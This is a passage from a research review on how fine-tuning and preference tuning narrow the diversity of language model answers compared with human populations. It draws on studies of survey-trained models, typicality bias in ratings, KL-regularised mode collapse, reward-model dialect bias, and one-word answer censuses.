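Every fine-tuned version produced at least 200 distinct sets of beliefs. But the version with the most, 374, reproduced none of the 13 significant relationships in the human data, which describe how people's beliefs depend on the situation and affect their decisions. Even the best version missed three of these relationships and produced three that were not in the human data. Wang and colleagues conclude that such models could help researchers plan a study but should not replace its participants.

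Fine-tuning did make one connection between belief and action more like people's. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 almost always robbed the beach it considered most likely to be protected. People who considered one beach the most likely to be protected robbed it 24.7% of the time, and the two versions trained on all eight conditions did so 23.8% and 24.4% of the time. The match with people improved steadily as the training data covered more conditions, and it tended to be closer for the balanced versions than for the random ones.

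Balanced sampling was less successful at matching minority participants' beliefs, as including more minority participants in the training data did not reliably bring the simulated beliefs closer to theirs. All six versions cut the distance between simulated and human beliefs by roughly half or more, but the distance was smallest for white participants even when the training data were balanced.

There are at least two possible reasons for this. One is that ethnicity was a poor guide to beliefs in this game. When Wang and colleagues removed the demographic descriptions from one version's training data, its distances hardly changed. The other is that a small group's answer shares are uncertain, which tends to increase the measured distance even for a perfect model. The result is therefore weak evidence against balanced sampling in general, but it does show that balancing a few dozen or a few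 hundred people by ethnicity does not guarantee an improvement.

### Training on a whole group's answers at once

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained models to predict the share of a group that chose each answer, instead of individual answers. Their dataset, SubPOP, has 3,229 training questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, with answer shares for each of 22 demographic and political groups. Each prompt contains a group and a question, and training minimizes the KL divergence from the group's shares to the model's. For the forum described earlier, a single training example would contain the full 70/20/10 split.

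An earlier method they describe keeps only each group's most popular answer. The forum's 70/20/10 becomes 100/0/0, and a model that fits its training data perfectly will always answer A. The developer sharpens the distribution while preparing the data, before any training. A dataset based on a broad, representative survey can therefore still teach a model to ignore minority answers.

Suh and colleagues tested their models on about 500 questions covering topics absent from the training data. They used Wasserstein distance, which measures how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. Moving an answer from "very likely" to "somewhat likely" adds less to the distance than moving it to "very unlikely". Guessing an equal share for every option gave a distance of 0.178. Four untuned models scored between 0.138 and 0.173 with their best prompts, and the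 fine-tuned models scored between 0.094 and 0.106. Two samples of real people differed by about 0.031. The fine-tuned models did about as well on questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs.

In the smallest model, fine-tuning closed 38% to 54% of the gap to the human level for each of the 22 groups. It helped about as much with groups left out of the training data, such as people aged 65 and over. The model also learned to tell groups apart. After fine-tuning, but not before, naming a level of education in the prompt brought its answers closer to those of people with that education.

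Suh and colleagues suggest that the gains were even because every group had the same number of training examples. That seems to conflict with the balanced sampling result, but SubPOP has thousands of questions per group, and each set of answer shares comes from many people, while Wang and colleagues could represent each minority with only a few people. Balancing may work better when the data already describe each group accurately.

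A model can reduce Wasserstein distance by getting either the average or the spread right, so these results support the idea that survey data restore variety, but less directly than the collision ratios do.

### Sequences of choices

The surveys treat each answer as a separate event, whereas people are usually consistent from one choice to the next. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people. They applied the training penalty only to the participants' choices, so the model did not learn to write experimental instructions. On people whose data they had held out, the resulting model, Centaur, gave the choice a person actually made a probability of about 0.64 on average. For Llama before fine-tuning it was about 0.56. (These are geometric averages.)

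A model could achieve this by predicting a typical participant well. To test whether Centaur had learned the range of participants' behavior, Binz and colleagues had it complete three kinds of experiment by itself, adding its earlier choices to the prompt. In one, some people repeat whatever choice last earned a reward, while others work out which outcome each first choice is likely to lead to. Centaur's simulated runs included both strategies and mixtures of the two, as the human data did.

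This suggests that fine-tuning can preserve differences between people as well as variation in single answers. However, Binz and colleagues judged the match from plots of the strategies, and Centaur had been trained on this type of experiment, so the variety of its answers on unfamiliar tasks is less certain. Wang and colleagues cite later work in which Centaur's moral judgments differed systematically from people's. Pirolli, Ritter and Stocco (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, object that Centaur models behaviour without modelling cognition. This is a serious objection to Centaur as a theory of the mind, but matters less for simulating a population, where the aim is to reproduce behaviour.

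### Partisan tweets

Social media posts are cheaper than surveys and cover more topics, so researchers have also tried to learn a community's opinions from them. *CommunityLM* (Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on 4.76 million tweets by Republicans and another on the same number by Democrats. For each of 30 public figures and social groups, each model completed a sentence such as "Joe Biden is the" 1,000 times. A classifier scored the completions as positive, neutral or negative, and the average score served as the party's opinion. The results were compared with a national survey of which party's voters felt warmer towards each person or group. With the best wording, the models identified the correct party 97% of the time, compared with 93% for searching the tweets for surnames and averaging their sentiment.

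This test is a poor measure of variety because the average hides any disagreement within a party. A model that always produced its party's most common opinion could get a perfect score. The next-word probabilities are more informative. After "Dr. Fauci is a", referring to the American government scientist who advised on Covid-19, the Republican model's most likely words were "liar" at 3.0%, "joke" at 2.7% and "hero" at 2.1%. The Democratic model gave "hero" 10.4%. The Republican model therefore still gave some probability to a view that was far more common on the other side, and neither model was close to always giving the same answer.

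The models copied heavily, perhaps because training went through the tweets ten times. About 65% of the Republican model's completions and 70% of the Democratic model's appeared word for word in the training data. This copying ties each model closely to whoever tweeted most, although copying from millions of tweets does not by itself make answers uniform. Jiang and colleagues identified Republicans as people who followed at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones, which leaves out anyone who followed politicians from both parties. This gave them 72,186 accounts, with an average of about 66 tweets each. The most active users probably supplied many more.

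*Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases*, the 2023 study of partisan Twitter posts mentioned earlier, measured how models completed sentences beginning "We are" and "They are". Before fine-tuning, the odds of a negative completion were 1.8 times as high for "They are" as for "We are". After fine-tuning on partisan tweets, they were 6.5 times as high. The odds of a positive completion were 1.9 times as high for "We are" as for "They are" before fine-tuning and 4.6 times as high afterwards, so hostility to outsiders grew more than warmth towards the group.

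To find the cause of the bias, the researchers trained GPT-2 again on edited versions of the tweets. Removing half of the sentences that were hostile to outsiders or positive about the group made only a small difference. Removing all of both kinds brought the bias back to about its original level or below. This is strong evidence that the slant came from the content of the tweets. The study does not show sharpening, because it compared the models with their own earlier versions and not with the rate of hostility in the tweets. A model can also be hostile in many ways, so a rise in hostility does not necessarily mean a narrower range of answers.

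### Forums and archives

More recently, *Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse* (Pazzaglia, Vendetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model trained on 16 polarised Reddit forums tended to give increasingly extreme replies, but this paper too gives no figures for the increase.

Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues (2026), in *RedditPersona*, collected 16 million comments from 112 Reddit forums about city life. They grouped the users in five ways, including by the forum they used most and by the similarity of what they wrote. For each way of grouping, they fine-tuned a small model, Granite 4.1-3B, on the ten largest groups. The prompt named the group whose reply the model should imitate.

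Grouping users by forum made the model's replies easiest to attribute to the right group, with a classifier reaching an accuracy score of 0.26, where guessing would give about 0.10. But these replies were also less like real comments than those from any other grouping. They scored 0.08 on MAUVE, which measures how closely a collection of generated text resembles a collection of human text, compared with 0.21 when the groups consisted of people who wrote about similar things. The untuned model scored 0.03. The model may have exaggerated whatever distinguished each forum from the others. Confirming this would require running the same classifier on real comments to see whether they were harder to attribute.

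The fine-tuned models also used a narrower vocabulary. Their distinct-1 scores were between 0.08 and 0.12, compared with 0.26 for the untuned model. Ghaffari and colleagues sampled different numbers of replies from different models, which can affect this score. More importantly, they did not use the score to compare the models with real commenters, who may repeat common words just as often. The replies answered different posts, so the scores do not measure how often a model would give the same answer to the same post.

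A historical archive is narrow in a different way, because nobody can collect more answers from the people who wrote it. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on about 2,000 passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. A program that estimates when a text was written could hardly distinguish the model's passages from real ones. Human experts did better in a second test, which used models trained on about 200 passages each. When asked to find the real passage among four, they chose it 56% of the time and the fine-tuned model's passage 30% of the time.

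Fine-tuning therefore changed the style more completely than the content. Underwood and colleagues did not measure variety, but their result makes it harder to measure, because some of the range in a model's answers may come from modern ideas it learned in pretraining rather than from the narrow archive. Even a model that matched the archive perfectly would not represent everyone who lived at the time. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns against treating a model of historical text as a person drawn from a past population, because written records leave out much everyday speech and many marginalised people.

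### Why polls and posts can have opposite effects

Suh and colleagues compared their survey-trained models, on the same questions, with an existing method that fine-tunes several models on text from different communities, then has another model combine their opinions. The community method was better than prompting at identifying a group's most popular answer, cutting the error rate from 73% to 56%. But it misjudged how many people gave that answer, and its Wasserstein distance was 0.285, worse than the 0.178 from guessing equal shares. The community text may not be the cause, since Suh and colleagues point out that instruction-tuned models like the one combining the opinions tend to put most of their probability on one option.

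None of these studies trained the same model on both survey answers and posts from the same people, so explanations of the difference are partly inference. The best-supported one is that the models differed in how varied their output was before fine-tuning. The untuned models in the survey experiments mostly gave much more uniform answers than people did, so learning from almost any large sample of people would have widened their range. A base model starts with a broader range of voices, so learning to write like one community would probably narrow it.

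The form of the data probably matters too. A survey puts the same question to thousands of people, so the training examples include different answers to it and reflect how common each one is. On a forum, a comment may have only one reply, so the model has to infer the range of opinion from similar conversations. Survey answers are also a single letter, so small errors can't build up as they can over a long text.

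The third difference is who gets counted, and how often. A survey records one answer per person, including people who would never have posted about the subject, while forum data counts people each time they post. Suppose a forum's members are split 70/20/10 between answers A, B and C, and those who answer A post five times as often as the others. The posts are then split about 92/5/3. A model that matches the split in the posts exactly has an R of 1.58 against the members, even though training has added no sharpening.

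However, a vocal group can widen the range of answers. If the members who answer C post five times as often as the others, the posts are split 50/14/36, and the model's R against the members is 0.74. The model would then look too varied, because it would make a view held by one member in ten seem more than three times as common as it is.

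## Preference ratings and the pull towards familiar answers

Unlike survey answers and forum posts, preference ratings do not show how common each answer is. Training a model on them can stop it from giving minority answers that many raters liked, and this would happen faster if the raters preferred familiar text.

### From ratings to a reward

Most developers start by training a reward model, which reads a prompt and a reply and outputs a single number, the reward. They fit it to the ratings with the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives the probability that a rater prefers reply 1 to reply 2:

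exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for replies 1 and 2. Equal rewards mean that raters are evenly split, and if r₁ is 0.85 higher than r₂, 70% of raters prefer reply 1.

The next step is to train the language model to earn a higher average reward. With no other constraint, the best strategy is to give the highest-scoring reply every time, however small its lead. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls this outcome preference collapse. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually a copy of the model from just before preference tuning. The penalty is the KL divergence from the new model to the reference model, multiplied by a number called β. A large β keeps the new model close to the reference. The best possible trade-off between reward and penalty has an exact solution:

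new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. DPO trains the model directly on the ratings, without a separate reward model, but the target solution is the same.

### A bonus for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters reward text for being familiar as well as for being good. They cite psychological research in which people liked things more after repeated exposure and judged easily processed text to be truer and better. They call the result typicality bias. Their measure of familiarity is the logarithm of the probability that a base model gives a text, since base models learn which text is common. The reward is then

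reward = true quality + α × log(reference probability)

plus a term that is the same for every reply to a prompt and so cancels out. The number α is the strength of the bias, and it is zero if raters care only about quality.

Putting this reward into the exact solution gives a factor of exp(α × log(reference probability) / β), which is the reference probability raised to the power α/β. The solution already contains the reference probability once, so the two combine:

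new probability ∝ (reference probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels in the rescaling. Each answer's new probability is then proportional to its reference probability raised to the power 1 + α/β. Any positive α makes that power greater than 1, which shifts probability from rare answers to common ones. Sampling at a temperature below 1 has the same effect on a one-token answer, but here training changes the model's own probabilities.

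Suppose the reference model has learned the forum's 70/20/10 split perfectly and raters consider the three answers equally good. With α at 0.57, a value from Zhang and colleagues' tests, and β at 1, the power is 1.57 and the new shares are about 84/12/4. With β at 0.1, the power is 6.7 and the model gives answer A more than 99.9% of the time. These values of β are illustrative, because the effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards.

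The formula favours the most common wording, as a low temperature does, even when that wording expresses a minority view. In the earlier example, 40% of a group say "Yes" and 60% disagree in six equally common ways. With the same α and a β of 0.1, the model would say "Yes" more than 99.9% of the time.

More ratings would not solve this problem because, as Skobelev and colleagues point out, even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve typicality bias.

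### Testing for the bonus

To test whether α is positive, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each reply separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They calculated each reply's average log-probability per token under two base models and tested whether the difference predicted which reply had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. A reply whose log-probability was higher by one standard deviation would get the higher helpfulness rating about 59% of the time. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, α fell to between 0.46 and 0.49.

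They also drew 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets and scored them with five base models. The preferred reply was the more probable one in 54% to 62% of pairs. This evidence is weaker because most of these datasets don't rate correctness separately, so the preferred replies may have been better. In addition, GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one dataset, and another mixed human and automatic ratings.

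Even the HelpSteer result could have other explanations. Two equally correct replies can differ in clarity or relevance, and a clear reply may be both easier to predict and more helpful. Length could also matter, because longer texts often have a higher average log-probability (the first few words are the hardest to predict) and raters may like the detail in longer replies. Familiarity was the only predictor in the matched comparison, so α could partly reflect clarity, relevance and length.

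A bigger difficulty is that the HelpSteer test used the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. The two are equal for a one-token answer, as in the forum example. For a reply of 100 tokens, the average is a hundredth of the total, so with β at 0.1 the power would be about 1.06 instead of 6.7. If the forum's three answers were fixed texts of that length, A would rise only from 70% to 72%. The test is good evidence that raters lean towards predictable text, but it does not show that they lean strongly enough to make long replies collapse.

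Some evidence comes from very short replies, where the formula predicts the strongest effect. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian (2025) had ten open reward models score every possible one-token reply to questions about values and found that they overvalued frequent tokens. The raters may have caused this, but the tendency could also have come from the pretrained language models that developers usually build reward models from.

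Many developers now use language models as raters, so it also matters whether models favour predictable text. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, describe earlier work in which model judges gave predictable text higher scores than human raters did, and test whether fine-tuning strengthens this tendency. Models from every training stage of two open families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, wrote short stories, and each model judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. When asked which story was better, no fine-tuned judge favoured the more predictable one by as much as one percentage point more than its base model did. The study used only ten story prompts, so the data could not rule out an increase of about 2.7 points on an average pair. The models were small, and the result does not show what people prefer.

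The stories became more predictable mostly during SFT, before preference tuning. Compared with stories written before any fine-tuning, Zephyr's stories had 24.9% lower surprisal per token after SFT and 24.0% lower after preference tuning, as measured by the other family's base model. For OLMo-2, the reductions were 9.2% and 7.0%. Preference tuning still had some effect, since each family's own final model assigned higher probability per token to the preference-tuned stories than to the SFT ones. But a bias in ratings cannot explain a change that happened during SFT, unless the SFT examples came from models that had already been through preference tuning.

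### Collapse without biased raters

Removing typicality bias would not guarantee variety. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show that the ratio between the probabilities of two replies in the exact solution equals their ratio in the reference model multiplied by exp(difference in reward / β). The table applies this formula to a reference model that has learned the forum's shares.

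| Reward | β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all three answers | Any | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.1 higher for A | 1 | 72% | 19% | 9% |
| 0.1 higher for A | 0.1 | 86% | 9% | 5% |
| 0.1 higher for A | 0.01 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| Equal quality, familiarity bonus of 0.57 | 1 | 84% | 12% | 4% |
| Equal quality, familiarity bonus of 0.57 | 0.1 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

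Answers with equal rewards keep their relative shares from the reference model, whatever the value of β. This is usually the case in mathematics, where every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong one earns 0. Training removes the wrong answers but doesn't make a rare correct solution more common relative to the other correct ones. If SFT has left a model giving one correct solution 98% of the time, the exact optimum keeps that imbalance.

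A small difference in reward can be enough to eliminate an answer. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a β of 0.001 as common. At that setting, if two answers are equally likely under the reference model and one has a reward just 0.1 higher, that answer becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. No reward model can measure quality precisely enough to justify such a ratio.

Preference tuning can concentrate probability on an answer that was rare in the source. If C's reward were 0.25 higher than A's, A would still be more common than C with β above about 0.13. Below that value C would be more common, and as β fell further it would take nearly all the probability. Typicality bias alone cannot make a rare answer the most common, and neither can a change of temperature.

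Differences of opinion among raters are enough to create a gap in reward. Suppose a reference model gives A and B equally often and 70% of raters prefer A. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A's reward is then 0.85 higher than B's. With β at 1, the tuned model answers A 70% of the time, in line with the raters. With β at 0.1, it gives B about once in 4,800 answers, although 30% of the raters preferred B. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves more generally that when groups disagree, RLHF and DPO can amplify the majority's preference by several orders of magnitude. This may partly explain why the survey model that Ziaei trained on preference pairs became less varied.

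The same paper traces the problem to the two parts of the KL divergence penalty. One part keeps the new model's replies likely under the reference model, and the other rewards the new model for spreading probability across many replies. Since β multiplies both, a developer who lowers it to let the model improve on the reference also weakens the incentive for variety.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) describes the penalty more favourably, concluding that it prevents mode collapse. It proves that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, the optimal model does too. The proof is compatible with the figures above, because a probability above zero can still be negligible. In the forum example with a familiarity bonus and a β of 0.1, the model would give answer C about twice in a million replies. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement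 Learning* (2026) has a more useful description for anyone concerned with minority answers. It says the pressure to collapse comes from maximising average reward and the penalty only opposes it, so developers have to tune β carefully.

Actual training can do worse than the exact solution. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output a random number that was either 1 or 2. Both numbers earned a reward of 1 if correctly formatted, so the exact solution would have kept the model's original ratio between them. Instead, across a range of β values, all but one run ended up producing a single number. This was usually, though apparently not always, 1, which the model had favoured from the start. Equal rewards cannot explain a complete collapse, so something in the training process must have contributed. Whichever number happened to come up more often early in a run may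 have received more reinforcement.

The effect was milder in a more realistic test, in which GX-Chen and colleagues trained another small model on prompts from real chatbot users, with rewards from a reward model. Two standard training methods lowered the model's score for variety of meaning from 0.220 to about 0.193 but increased its variety of wording. The number of clearly different answers hardly changed, from 4.0 before training to between 3.9 and 4.0 after. How much variety preference tuning removes therefore depends heavily on the task and the settings, as the difference between the two Olmo 3 lines also suggests.

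### Whose opinions earn high rewards

If rewards determine which answers a model keeps producing, it matters whose preferences they reflect. Developers have published little about the people who rated the answers in most preference datasets, so researchers have mainly tested the reward models trained on those datasets.

Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models on 493 questions from American opinion surveys. Each model scored every answer option, and Yang converted the scores into shares that add up to 1. Yang then compared these shares with the answers of 60 demographic groups, using a scale on which 1 is a perfect match. A second comparison used PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people from many countries rated chatbot replies.

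The overall match depended mostly on the model, ranging from 0.73 to 0.93 for all PRISM respondents together. But on the American surveys, the reward models had broadly similar rankings of which groups they matched best, with an average correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They most closely matched people from the South and people with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low. Agreement between the rankings was strong for income (0.91) and age (0.80), weak for ethnicity (0.30) and almost absent for citizenship (0.05).

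The reward models may have looked closest to poorer Southerners because of how the method measures similarity, rather than because the raters came from that group. A reward model that gives every option a similar score produces nearly equal shares, which will be closest to the answers of the most divided groups and furthest from those of groups with firm shared views, such as committed partisans. Comparing each group's answers with an equal split would show how much of the ranking this explains. Three of the seven reward models also came from the same project, OpenAssistant, which could have made the rankings more alike.

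Results on stereotypes are less consistent. Yang found that stereotyped preferences varied between reward models. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) evaluated 27 reward models and found that leading ones scored anti-stereotypical text higher for race and religion, but stereotypical text higher for gender and profession. These opposite biases nearly cancelled out in the average across categories. Among five models examined closely, the one that showed the least bias on one dataset had the strongest gender stereotypes on another. A shared taste among raters would not easily produce this pattern. Christian also found large differences between reward models with similar training objectives, and suggested that some biases towards identity groups may be side effects of training models to be harmless.

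### African American Language

Dialect tests familiarity more directly, because the same message can appear in two forms. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) studied African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. They took 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected reply, from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. They converted the prompts and replies from mainstream American English into African American Language, using rules that speakers of the dialect had checked, and ran 17 reward models on both versions.

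All 17 models were worse at picking the preferred reply in African American Language. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. One prompt asked for the code to a partner's phone. The reward model scored a refusal higher in the mainstream version, but in the converted version it gave the higher score to a reply that supplied a code.

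The models also gave the converted replies lower scores in general, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations depending on the model. When the prompt was in African American Language, every model scored a mainstream reply above one in the same dialect. Training with these reward models would therefore push a chatbot to answer speakers of the dialect in mainstream English.

The results changed when people had produced the text. Mire and colleagues tested 2,365 pairs of social media posts and transcribed speech, each with a human translation into mainstream English. Six reward models gave higher scores to the mainstream versions, nine gave higher scores to the African American Language versions, and two showed no significant difference. These texts had no prompts and were unlike normal chatbot replies, so the scores may be less meaningful. But raters had given text converted by one set of rules only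 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness, so in the rule-based tests the reward models may have been penalising awkward text as well as dialect.

Mire and colleagues found little African American Language in preference datasets and suggest that this partly explains the loss of accuracy. The loss is consistent with raters favouring what they know, but it would also occur if the reward model had seen too little of the dialect in pretraining to score it properly.

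### Familiar to people in general, or to the raters

Zhang and colleagues claim that people in general prefer familiar text. A narrow pool of raters may also prefer what is familiar to that pool, which is a separate claim with different consequences. Suppose a reference model gives three equally good answers in the public's shares of 40/35/25. If raters favour what is common among the public, with α at 0.57 and β at 1, the shares become 44/35/21. If the raters come from the forum and favour what is common there just as strongly, the shares become 61/26/13. A representative group of raters would prevent the second shift but not the first.

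The evidence for the general claim is moderately good. Preferred replies were more predictable in several datasets, the association survived a control for correctness, and psychological research supports the claim. However, the datasets are not a representative sample of people. The tests also used base models trained largely on web text to measure familiarity. Raters whose own reading and writing resembles that text would favour it under either claim, so a positive α cannot distinguish between them. A better test would have people from different language communities rate the same pairs, and measure familiarity separately with text from each community. Collections with ratings from several countries, such as the Community Alignment dataset, could help.

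The claim about narrow pools is plausible but has less direct support. Yang's study and the dialect study both tested finished reward models, with too little information about the raters to connect their backgrounds with the results. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) comes closer because it fine-tuned models on ratings from different groups. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants' ratings. The differences were consistent across seven model architectures, and training on emotional awareness had no significant effect on toxicity, the other quality tested. The choice of raters can therefore change a model's behaviour, but the experiment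 did not test whether each group rewarded text it found familiar.

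## Comparisons of finished models with human populations

The developers of most widely used chatbots have not published their fine-tuning data, so outside researchers cannot vary the data or question the people who supplied it. Researchers can still ask models and people the same questions. Comparing the answers measures the total gap between a finished model and a population, whatever combination of source bias, sharpening and sampling settings produced it.

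### One group's most common opinion

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs on 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew's American Trends Panel. They compared the probability each model gave to each option with the share of people in each of 60 demographic groups who chose it. Their score rescales Wasserstein distance so that 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the worst possible.

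One of the models, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, was trained with human feedback and typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. People disagree even within a political party, so a model like this cannot match any group closely. Santurkar and colleagues therefore tested whether it matched each group's most common answers, using a low temperature setting to sharpen the group's answer shares. On contentious topics, the model's answers resembled the sharpened answers of liberals and moderates. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%.

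Of the five ideological groups, text-davinci-003 matched liberals best, with a score of 0.72. But davinci, an OpenAI model without text-davinci-003's tuning, scored 0.77 for liberals and also scored higher for the other four groups. The tuned model was closer to liberals' most popular answers but further from the overall distribution of their answers. A researcher who looked only at the most popular answers would have concluded that the tuned model represented Democrats very well.

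### Everyday requests in five countries

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) used 60 ordinary requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom," because people rarely ask a chatbot to fill in an opinion poll. They classified most of the responses on two value axes that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion and custom, to secular-rational values, which emphasise reason and social change. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise individual autonomy.

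The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matching each country's population on characteristics such as age and education. Each person saw 20 of the requests and picked a favourite from four responses to each. One was the default reply of Llama 3.3, an open model. The others were a balanced response and one from each end of a value axis. A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice 0. The main analysis left out choices of the default reply and averaged the rest to place each person on a map of the two axes. In every country, people clustered around the middle, but many fell clearly into each quarter of the map. Most of the disagreement was among people in the same country rather than between countries.

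The researchers then had 21 models reply to the same requests. They used GPT-4o to compare each reply with the balanced response that people had seen and pick the one that better expressed, for example, secular-rational values. GPT-4o compared every pair in both orders, in case it favoured whichever response came first, and if the two results conflicted, the researchers used the more probable one. On the responses written for the survey, GPT-4o's choices matched the researchers' labels 80% to 84% of the time for the traditional axis and 88% to 91% for the survival axis, depending on the language.

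In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the quarter of the map that combines secular-rational and self-expression values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues report that these scores matched only 41% of human preferences. They calculated this by taking the lowest model score on each axis and counting the people who scored at least that high on both. The other 59% leaned further towards traditional or survival values than any model did. The 41% overstates the match because it includes people who were more secular than every model.

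Drawing several replies from one model usually failed to produce the missing viewpoints. Averaged across models, only 15% of sets of four replies included one expressing traditional values, and 30% included one expressing survival values. Raising the temperature did not reliably help. This matters for preference tuning because raters cannot reward responses they never see. The same paper proposes a way to collect more varied responses.

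The scoring probably makes the models look more extreme than they are. It counts a tie only when the judge's two verdicts are equally probable, so a reply that is slightly more secular than the balanced response scores 1. A person with equally mild views could choose the balanced response and score 0.5. The human scores are also noisy, because only about 14 of a typical participant's 20 requests concerned these two axes, or perhaps seven for each. Choosing at random among the three scored responses would produce scores with a standard deviation of about 0.15, so some of the spread among people reflects chance rather than stable disagreement. Neither problem explains why the models so rarely produced the traditional replies that many people chose.

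### Name a tree

One-word answers can be compared without a judge. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, gave 105 models 96 prompts of the form "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Each model answered every prompt eight times, at a requested temperature of 1. Parikh merged plurals and spelling variants, then counted two answers as the same only if the words matched exactly.

In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the total. "Oak" and "hammer" each made up 95% of the answers in their categories. In the median category, the top answer made up 58%. Of the answers to a prompt for any English word, 46% were "serendipity".

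Models answer a little differently each time, so Parikh measured how much of the variation was chance. For 41 of the models and 31 of the prompts, Parikh compared answers from July with answers from September and October. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets averaged 0.031 bits per category. Random halves of the same answers diverged by 0.028, so the models' collective answers had hardly changed in three months. For comparison, the divergence between the forum and the public in the earlier example is 0.069.

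The human figures come from a 2004 study in which American undergraduates listed as many members of a category as they could. Parikh used the first item on each person's list. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of 20 shared categories. On average, the top answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'.

| Answer | Share of model answers | Share of students' first answers |
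|---|---|---|
| "Oak" for a tree | 95% | 31% |
| "Orange" for a fruit | 0.4% | 14% |
| "Tomato" for a vegetable | 0.2% | 11% |
| "Doctor" for an occupation | 32% | 33% |
| "United States" for a country | 0.2% | 66% |

The last row shows that people's answers can be narrow too. Most of the students named their own country, while the models named a range of countries, including Japan, France and Canada.

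Each model contributed up to eight answers and each student only one, which could have distorted the comparison. But the gap remained when Parikh gave each model one vote, for its most frequent answer. In the 14 categories with complete human data, each group's top answer received 75% of the votes among models and 34% among students. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for students. Models and students shared a top answer in only five of those categories, so the models were not simply giving these students' most common answers more often.

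The models were also not simply choosing common words. The winning answer was the most frequent word in general text in only 14 of the 96 categories. It averaged 63% of answers, compared with the 12% expected if models had picked among the same answers in proportion to word frequency. This rules out a simple form of the familiarity explanation, based on word frequency, but not the form based on a base model's probabilities, which depend on the prompt.

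Individual models differed a lot. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 1.2 different answers in eight attempts, while Microsoft's Phi-4 averaged about five. Many of Phi-4's unusual answers were valid, but some did not fit the category, such as "barometer" for a type of weather.

### Simulated survey respondents

Models that stand in for survey respondents need to reproduce both the spread of answers to each question and the relationships between answers. *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared data generated by 15 models with seven real datasets, four of which followed people over time. The comparison covered the distribution of single variables, links between pairs of variables, predictions from several variables at once, and the sequence of events in people's lives and how it related to their other characteristics. The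 models tended to reduce varied populations to a few simplified types.

The models did worst on life events. According to a review by Hou and Wang (2026), *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, they passed almost none of the tests on the distribution of event sequences. Hou and Wang caution that pass rates depend on sample size, because a test with enough data will detect even a small difference. A pass rate near zero therefore doesn't show how large the errors were.

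Xie and colleagues limit their conclusion to simulations that give the model little information about each person. A model given only someone's age and sex may produce a stereotype, whatever its training. Hou and Wang describe a study of 1,052 American adults in which models given only demographic details correctly predicted 60.4% of answers to survey questions held back for testing. Adding interviews and other survey answers raised this to 72.8%. People who answered the questions twice gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. Some of the apparent lack of variety in simulated surveys may therefore come from prompts with too little detail about each person. Xie and colleagues also found preliminary evidence that training on social science data helps, which agrees with the results from models fine-tuned on survey answers.

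A model can match average human responses and still lose the differences between groups. In the simulated election survey by Bisbee and colleagues, the averages were fairly close to the human ones, but 48% of the regression coefficients differed significantly from those in the human data.

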